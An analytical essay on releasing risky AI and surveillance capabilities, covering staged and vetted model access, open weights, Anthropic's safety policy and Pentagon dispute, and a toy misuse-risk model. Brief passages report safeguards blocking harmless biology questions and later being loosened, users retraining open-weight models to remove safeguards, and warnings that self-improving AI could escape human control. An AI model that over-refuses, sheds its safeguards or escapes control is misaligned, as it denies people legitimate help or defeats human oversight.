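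In other fields, publishing risky work can help attackers without giving defenders a quick fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Similarly, instructions for enriching uranium would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb in the 1960s, but would not have helped either country build better bomb shelters.

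Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the master keys case, because it exploits ordinary social habits that no software update can change. People recognize colleagues by their voices, for example, and in 2019 criminals telephoned a company using software that imitated its chief executive's voice. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, because attackers can test their fakes against it and use the ones that get through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing does in software security.

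Face search fits the framework well. People at a demonstration can't change their faces, so a paper that improves matching by a few points helps the police more than the marchers. Outside tests such as *Gender Shades* don't depend on publication either. But the framework depends on attackers and defenders being different people, and a police force that searches for both lost children and demonstrators is both defender and attacker. The framework also covers only the means of misuse, and leaves out how publishing makes the work respectable.

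Their hardest advice is that authors should ignore the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Redmon's case gives some support to both sides of this dispute. His leaving changed almost nothing, since others released YOLOv4 two months later, but that might not have happened if most of his colleagues had left too.

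### GPT-2, released in four steps

Much of this debate began with GPT-2, a language model that now seems harmless. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write several plausible paragraphs on a subject from a sentence or two. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

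OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss when results should stay unpublished.

According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, academics who worked on language mostly disapproved of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, and some thought the model was unremarkable and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. The online magazine The Gradient published a plea for full release and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

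In May OpenAI settled on a "staged release", in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Selected partners could study the full model before its public release. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides such choices into what to release, when, and to whom, and OpenAI was by then adjusting all three.

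The nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full produced some evidence about its risks. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not good enough to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one comment in 100 came from a machine, people would have written about 84% of the comments it flagged.

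OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the final release. Its caution may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent, and the experiment gave no way to determine which. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

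Other developers responded in different ways. The University of Washington researchers behind Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news, at first gave the weights of its larger versions only to people who emailed them, then made the weights public several months later. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but decided not to because he wanted to support a norm of caution. Salesforce released its model, CTRL, in full immediately. Its chief scientist argued that defenders needed the tools, as they do in information security, an analogy that Shevlane and Dafoe distrust.

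OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) recommended staged release to others. The larger change was that withholding models became normal. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers and never released the weights, and most leading American laboratories later did the same with their best models. Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned in 2019 that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and they wanted established institutions to govern such decisions. Those institutions mostly did not exist when selling access became a good business.

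### Vetted access in 2025 and 2026

Companies that keep a model's weights private can offer different versions to different users. In August 2025 OpenAI described a programme that gave vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5. The most developed example so far is from Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organizations that protect important software.

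Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the two were the same model with different safeguards. When Fable users asked about certain risky subjects, an older, weaker model answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Working with the US government, Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

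Anthropic has since widened access. In August it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but it kept blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Two weeks later it made Mythos available in its security product and announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. On 9 November it invited cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations to apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, while anyone could use Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

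This arrangement makes more sense for cybersecurity than for biology. If a bank's engineers use Mythos to find a flaw, they can repair it before criminals have similar models. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports early access for defenders in such cases. It offers weaker support in virology, since every attempt at a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, has failed. Anthropic still bars virology for ordinary users, which is consistent with that.

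The sequence also looks like the small steps that Volokh described, with each release a little wider than the last and none large enough to provoke a dispute. But the steps were public, and outsiders did intervene. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic had to pull earlier versions after government directives. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Microsoft could not retrieve its photographs.

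The public has less say in who passes vetting. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and a large group of Stanford colleagues proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release. They worried that testers who depend on a company for access might be afraid to publish unflattering results. Anthropic runs its own verification programmes, so a researcher it turns down has no such board to appeal to.

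### Tiers for open weights

Developers who publish weights give up this control. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range from fully closed models, through staged, hosted and paid access, to downloadable weights and finally to models whose data and code are public too. A model can easily become more open than its developer intended. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

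Most proposals try to decide before release which models are safe to publish. Meta's February 2025 framework said the company would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act, but not to restrict open weights yet.

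A rule for publishing risky models needs a realistic test, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a better test than counting how often a model refuses dangerous questions, but it measures only what a skilled team can do with the techniques available at the time.

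In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that the models never learned the material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than models with safeguards added after training. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering the training data protects best against people who don't already have that information, roughly the Goldilocks group.

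Such rules bind only the developers who accept them. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone who wants to remove its safeguards can work on a private copy. Each new open model also makes releasing the next one seem less harmful, because its developer can say that it adds little to what people already have. OpenAI used a version of this argument in May 2019, when it noted that many others could already train a model like the one it was about to release. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask what happens when everyone reasons this way.

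### Time to adapt or time to get used to it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in support of gradual release in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that governments can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because these capabilities get cheaper every year. She recommended using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences.

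The critics also expect people to adjust during that interval, but by ceasing to object. Both kinds of adjustment can happen at once. A bank that stops accepting a voice as proof of identity after the faked telephone call of 2019 has adapted. A customer who has got used to such calls but still trusts the voice is no safer, and may be less likely to complain to a legislator who could act.

Gradual release is therefore easiest to justify when someone can list what defenders did with the extra time. For a model that finds software flaws, the list would be the flaws engineers repaired before similar models became public. For GPT-2, it would include little more than some research and a detector that OpenAI did not trust on its own. For face search, besides asking for a law, it is hard to think of anything protesters could have done with a few more years' warning.

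No single company controls how much time defenders have between a vetted release and the public availability of similar models. If another developer publishes comparable weights six months after the vetted release, defenders will have had six months to prepare, whatever the first company planned.

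## Developers who build a risky capability in order to guard against it

Some companies justify building a dangerous capability by saying that competitors will probably catch up soon. They argue that if someone less careful is going to build it anyway, a careful developer should get there first, study the danger and help shape the rules. People accepted the invented child-protection agency because they liked its purpose. These developers can rely less on that kind of approval, because they agree with their critics that the capability is dangerous and ask for trust in how they will handle it.

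Two of the leading AI companies began this way, founded by people who distrusted the existing developers. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, partly over its approach to safety, founded Anthropic.

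### The case for building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, a careful one can lower the risk for everybody. He says the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and guard their models, so they are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt and press governments for rules. Amodei calls the effect on competitors a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

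The best evidence for this is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework published in September 2023 for deciding what safeguards a model needs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Competitors would probably have found the same rules easier to dismiss as impractical if an outside campaigner had proposed them.

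Amodei admits that taking the lead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. Suppose that disaster has a 30% chance if reckless developers lead and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If a careful developer joins and has an even chance of taking the lead, the risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time and raises both risks by half, to 45% and 15%, the overall risk is 30% again, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

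The argument also depends on the claim that someone will build the capability anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that declining to build either deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Others deny that the outcome is settled. In a forum exchange in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin answered "Nope" to the claim that human-level AI is coming regardless, and suggested that the companies' freedom to continue depends on most people knowing little about the danger.

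Face search gives some support to the claim that if one developer holds back a risky capability, another will build it. Google held its version back, and Clearview AI built one within a few years. But a handful of people could build Clearview's system from published research. The most advanced AI models need enormous amounts of money and computing power, so few organizations can build them, and each one's decision to take part matters more. "Someone will build it" is therefore a weaker excuse for developing those models than for developing face search.

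A defensive reason for building a risky capability can disappear after the work has begun. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a sensible promise, but Rotblat's colleagues show how easily people carry on with a project after their first reason for joining has gone.

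The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will probably go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges only by results would tell George to take the job, and Williams thought this reasoning gave too little weight to George's own convictions. George's choice is easier to defend than that of a company that wants to lead the field, because he does good by working slowly, while the company has to work at least as fast as the people it is worried about.

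### What a respected developer's participation tells others

Critics reply that a careful developer makes the work respectable. An engineer who would never join a reckless company may join a cautious one, and a legislator who sees worried experts building the capability may conclude that it is less dangerous than they say.

This could cancel the benefit even if the careful developer speeds nobody up. In the first set of numbers, joining cut the risk from 30% to 20%. Suppose governments would have had a one-in-three chance of stopping everyone if no respected company had taken part. The risk without the careful developer would then also have been 20%, two-thirds of 30%. If its participation removes that chance, joining does not reduce the risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the disagreement is largely about the chance of a halt.

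Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for responsible practices. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Amodei and the critics therefore both think that a reputation for caution attracts people who might otherwise have stayed away. They disagree about whether those people make the work safer or only increase the amount of it.

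Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that Anthropic never deserved the reputation. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, which criminals have already used to commit fraud and write malware. If she is right, a developer's sincere care about one danger can lend respectability to a product that creates others.

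There is less evidence that a respected developer quietens opposition. Three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic did not reconcile Jacob Coxon to the work. Fortune (2026) reported that he resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The signatories of the November statement also based their case on Anthropic's own candid warnings that self-improving AI could escape human control, much as Singaporeans drew an argument from Balakrishnan's promise about TraceTogether.

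### The statement and the February policy

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement and published it the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power for the greater good. They included Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several leading mathematicians, campaigners for a halt to AI development, and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November and that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion.

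According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting that ability to investors as an advantage, of weakening its safety policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The second accusation is the easiest to check. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding measures into the recommendations and said it could not commit to them unilaterally.

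Anthropic justified the change by using the argument for building as an argument against pausing. It wrote that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund found that the change was real but smaller than it looked. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its standards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones, so the promise had always been conditional. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short. It now starts from a lower one that it will raise if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the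 impression that the promise was binding.

They first reacted negatively but came to think the new version was better on balance, because it is more honest and requires regular published reports on risk. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies reason to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a wider retreat, though it is hard to know how much of it Anthropic's example caused.

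### Fourteen days

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei answered the charge of racing by writing that his strategy is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to match, not to beat careless companies to the technology. He wrote that this has some effect even when the company setting the example isn't in the lead. He still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants legislation to slow development, including a waiting period before companies may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

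Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which Amodei said allowed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait extremely inadequate. If six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, he calculates, waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. His calculation omits the longer training delay and the chance that a small voluntary step makes a law easier to pass. Still, the difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much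 Anthropic will sacrifice for safety when it has to act alone.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had objected to the first essay on different grounds. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This argument applies however good the developer's intentions are.

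Other critics of the companies think that a developer should stop. The writer Scott Alexander argued in the autumn against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, read Alexander as defending a plan in which the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought this was the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both groups accelerate because they believe they are the good guys. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*,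 sided with those who want developers to stop but thought the practical differences were smaller than they first appeared.

Geoffrey Irving, who later signed the statement, made the most useful proposal in this argument. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he suggests that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but the pause would test the claim that someone else will build it anyway, which companies now only assert. Irving also warns that a promise to pause if others do is harder to keep than it sounds, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors.

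### Google's pledge and OpenAI's rule

Companies have a longer record on weapons and surveillance, and their staff have sometimes resisted the work. In 2017 Google began supplying software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees argued in a signed letter that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned.

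That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said there that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Project Maven continued with other contractors.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and companies and governments with shared values should work together on it. By then, protesting inside the company had become riskier for employees. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 of them after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

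OpenAI's usage rules banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said the old wording had seemed to rule out work most people would welcome, such as cybersecurity tools and help for military veterans. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon said would cover both office work and "warfighting".

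This sequence fits the critics' account better than almost anything in the history of police cameras. A benign use justified relaxing the rule, a defensive use followed, and within 18 months the company was working on combat. Nobody had to build a new model for each step. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made defence work more respectable in the technology industry, and the contracts were large. Those factors could have produced the same result even if nobody had become used to riskier uses.

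Other developers made shifts similar to OpenAI's. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic started working with the American military early, joining with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024 to supply its Claude models to intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

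In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and the department threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it under a Cold War production law. On 26 February Amodei answered that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

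The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

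OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February. According to the passages it published, the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. A few days later, after an outcry, OpenAI added that the department would not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. The two companies' limits sound alike, but Anthropic wanted its own rules to bind the department, while OpenAI largely relied on rules that the government can change. Amodei had pointed out that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would not prevent this.

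Anthropic's earlier cooperation strengthened its refusal in some ways. Anthropic could refuse only because the department wanted something it had, and its models were already running on classified networks, where no competitor could replace them in a day. It also had a contract to point to. Nobody could easily describe it as hostile to the armed forces, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing its position.

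But cooperation had also narrowed what developers refused to do. In 2018, Google staff objected to software that drew boxes around vehicles. Eight years later, engineers supported a company that supplied far more capable software for intelligence and planning but objected to two uses. Amodei's objection to one of these, fully autonomous weapons, was mainly practical. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for them, that they might one day prove critical to national defence, and that he had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. This objection gets weaker as the software improves, as does the objection that face recognition makes too many mistakes.

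Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the department, which had a replacement supplier within hours. It mainly made the disagreement public. If no company had taken a contract, there would have been no terms to argue about. But if Anthropic alone had stayed out, the department would probably have got its "any lawful use" terms from another company, with little public argument about surveillance.

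### Weapons that set norms before any treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), and in a book four years later, the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces set standards of appropriate behaviour by developing, testing and using weapons, and that people who watch only the meetings miss this. Operators, engineers and officers work out in practice how much human control is enough, so a standard already exists by the time diplomats take up the question.

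Their main evidence comes from air defence. Since about 1980 navies have used guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile and fire without further orders once a sailor has switched it to automatic. Bode and Tom Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had gradually turned operators from decision-makers into supervisors of a machine, often with seconds to react and little understanding of how it reached its result. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The operators had about a minute to decide, and a Pentagon science panel later found that the army had trained such crews to trust the software.

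Bode and Huelss argue that states accepted a minute's supervision as human control by continuing to use the weapons. No government announced this standard. They also argue that many states then confined the Geneva talks to future, fully autonomous systems, leaving the existing ones unquestioned. The companies' contracts seem to follow the same pattern. When OpenAI had to say what limits would apply to autonomous weapons, it cited a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets the department decide what is appropriate.

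The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had already accepted much of this account of how practice creates norms, but they drew the opposite conclusion. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons and argued that the United States should develop them gradually and explain its standards publicly, so that others would adopt those standards before worse ones took hold. This is Amodei's argument applied to states. If Bode and Huelss are right that practice creates norms, a government that doesn't develop the weapons lets those that do set the norms.

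A more basic objection is that common practice isn't the same as an accepted rule. Armies laid landmines for most of the 20th century, yet 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that when a state breaks a rule and defends itself by claiming an exception, it confirms the rule. So a weapon's long use makes a ban harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out. The landmine comparison is limited, though, because autonomy is a function and not a type of weapon, as Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer point out in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), which compares campaigns against weapons. Campaigners can't photograph the setting that lets a gun fire by itself the way they can photograph a mine.

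The history of air defence weapons counts against both sides of the debate over open development. These weapons were never secret, since navies displayed them and manufacturers advertised them. Hardly anyone objected to how they worked, because they shot down missiles and protected sailors, and this is how the critics expect a benign first use to win acceptance. But the details that mattered, such as how long an operator had to act and what the training taught, came out mainly through accident inquiries.

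### Blame for what others do

If police in the invented city use the system to search for demonstrators, the police are to blame. The agency that built it may also be to blame, since one party's blame doesn't reduce another's.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), explained the common view that a second person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the causal link between the first person's conduct and the harm. Someone who sells a kitchen knife, for example, has not caused a stabbing committed with it. An exception is when the first person had a duty to guard against that act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen after he went out and left the house unlocked. The agency's position is similar, because it could easily have kept other people's photographs out of the system, and Delhi shows that it should have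 foreseen the request.

A developer's ability to prevent misuse depends on what it still controls. A researcher cannot withdraw a published method, so any blame concerns the decision to publish. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse each new customer, so its responsibility lasts longer. Responsibility also depends on whether the developer sells the harmful use, as Clearview AI did when it offered face search directly to the police, or only fails to prevent it.

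The fact that someone else would have done it does little to reduce blame. Christopher Kutz, a law professor who signed the November statement, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they knowingly take part in even when their own contribution makes no difference. Otherwise, no member of a large enough group would be responsible for what the group does. This principle applies to an engineer who knowingly helps to build a tool for watching demonstrators. It doesn't easily apply to the agency's engineers, who thought they were helping to find children. Their blame has to depend on what they could reasonably have foreseen.

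Responsibility for making something acceptable is harder to assign, because other people have to be persuaded and could have decided differently. If a competitor abandons its safeguards and cites Anthropic's February policy, the competitor made that choice. But Amodei credits Anthropic when other companies copy its good practices. A developer that takes credit for its influence has to accept some of the blame when its example leads others to lower their standards.

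## Open development compared with the alternatives

How much blame a developer deserves depends partly on what else it could have done. The child-protection agency in the invented city could have built face search in secret, openly with no limits on later use, or openly under an enforced purpose limit. It could also have built nothing, in which case a company might have sold the police something similar.

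### A simple model

The three probabilities that make up the risk of misuse also give a rough way to compare these options:

Chance of harmful use = A × T × N

A is the chance that a would-be misuser has the means, T is the chance that they then try, and N is the chance that nobody stops them. Diffusion raises A, legitimation raises N, and oversight lowers N. The numbers below are made up, because nobody has measured these probabilities for any real system.

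| Option | A | T | N | Chance of harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in secret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Build openly without limits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Build openly with an enforced purpose limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Don't build, though others may | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.105 |

Secrecy keeps A low because many officials never hear of the system, but those who gain access to it meet little opposition. Openness lets more officials ask for access and more cities copy the idea, but it also lets residents and journalists object. An enforced purpose limit gives them a rule to cite, which here halves N. If the agency builds nothing, the police may still buy face search elsewhere, possibly without the public finding out.

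### When openness is safer than secrecy

Suppose T is the same either way, so that it cancels out. Openness is then safer only if

A(open) × N(open) < A(secret) × N(secret)

which is the same as

N(secret) ÷ N(open) > A(open) ÷ A(secret)

N has to fall by a larger factor than A rises. In the table, openness multiplies A by 1.6, so N must fall from 0.8 to below 0.5. Publicity alone lowers N only to 0.6, while the purpose limit lowers it to 0.3.

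Legitimation increases the share of attempts that oversight would have to stop. Without it, oversight would have to stop about 38% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to bring N from 0.8 down to 0.5. If legitimation alone would raise N to 0.96, oversight would have to stop about 48% to reach 0.5. The critics can therefore be right that legitimation happens and still be wrong that openness does more harm than good.

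Much depends on who is likely to misuse the capability. The police in the invented city could probably get access to the agency's system even if it were secret, and the police who sought Singapore's TraceTogether records were in much the same position. When A is about the same with or without secrecy, openness is safer if it lowers N on balance.

Open release changes A far more. In the earlier example based on Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publishing a paper raised the number of groups able to misuse a method sixfold, from 50 to 300. N would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.13 to offset that. A council hearing won't stop a stalker who has downloaded the program. Someone could consistently support building face search in public but oppose publishing the weights.

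Openness may also change T. It could raise T, because officials who have seen the public welcome a system may be more willing to ask for a new use of it. With the purpose limit in place, T could rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 before openness became as risky as secrecy. But oversight can also lower T, because a police chief who expects the council to refuse may never ask.

Not building looks slightly safer than building under a limit, but a small change in one estimate would reverse this result. The table assumes a 30% chance that the police get face search from somebody else. If that chance is above about 34%, the limited system becomes the safer choice. Even then, the limit has to cover every face search the police run, because a rule about the agency's own software would not stop a detective from searching through a Clearview account.

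### Severity, benefits and changes of government

Misuse that outsiders can't see may last longer. Suppose secret misuse lasts eight years on average and open misuse lasts two. The expected years of misuse are then 1.6 for secrecy (0.20 × 8) and 0.48 for open development without limits (0.24 × 2), which reverses their order in the table. That gap is plausible, given that the NSA collected Americans' phone records for 14 years. But openness could also make misuse more severe, if it led a hundred cities to copy the system.

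The table also does not include benefits. Building under an enforced limit adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of misuse compared with not building. Many residents would accept that increase if the agency would trace 30 children a year whom ordinary police work would miss, but fewer would if it would trace only one. Whether the benefit justifies the added risk is a value judgment that better estimates of A, T and N would not settle.

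The most serious omission is that the three factors can be correlated. Suppose the police already have the system, so A is 1, and there is an even chance the next government is hostile to protesters. T and N are both 0.1 under an ordinary government and 0.9 under a hostile one. Each averages 0.5, and multiplying their averages gives a risk of 0.25, but the true risk is 0.41 (half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81). The government most likely to attempt the misuse is also the most likely to get rid of the people who would stop it, as when the US Department of Homeland Security dropped its own face recognition rules before ICE began scanning people in the street.

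### The case for not building

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem, in which a discovery lets almost anyone destroy a city with ordinary materials. He thought only near-total surveillance might prevent such attacks, and he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output. It would take years to build, and the warning might come only days ahead, so a state could build it early and keep it mostly switched off.

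Bostrom accepted that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. He suggested designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He did not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

Requiring several bodies to agree protects well against one corrupt official, but much less well against a government that can replace the heads of all of them. The argument about panic resembles the AI companies' argument that someone less careful would build the capability anyway, and neither can be checked until it is too late. Building the capability and keeping it on standby also sets A at 1 for every future government.

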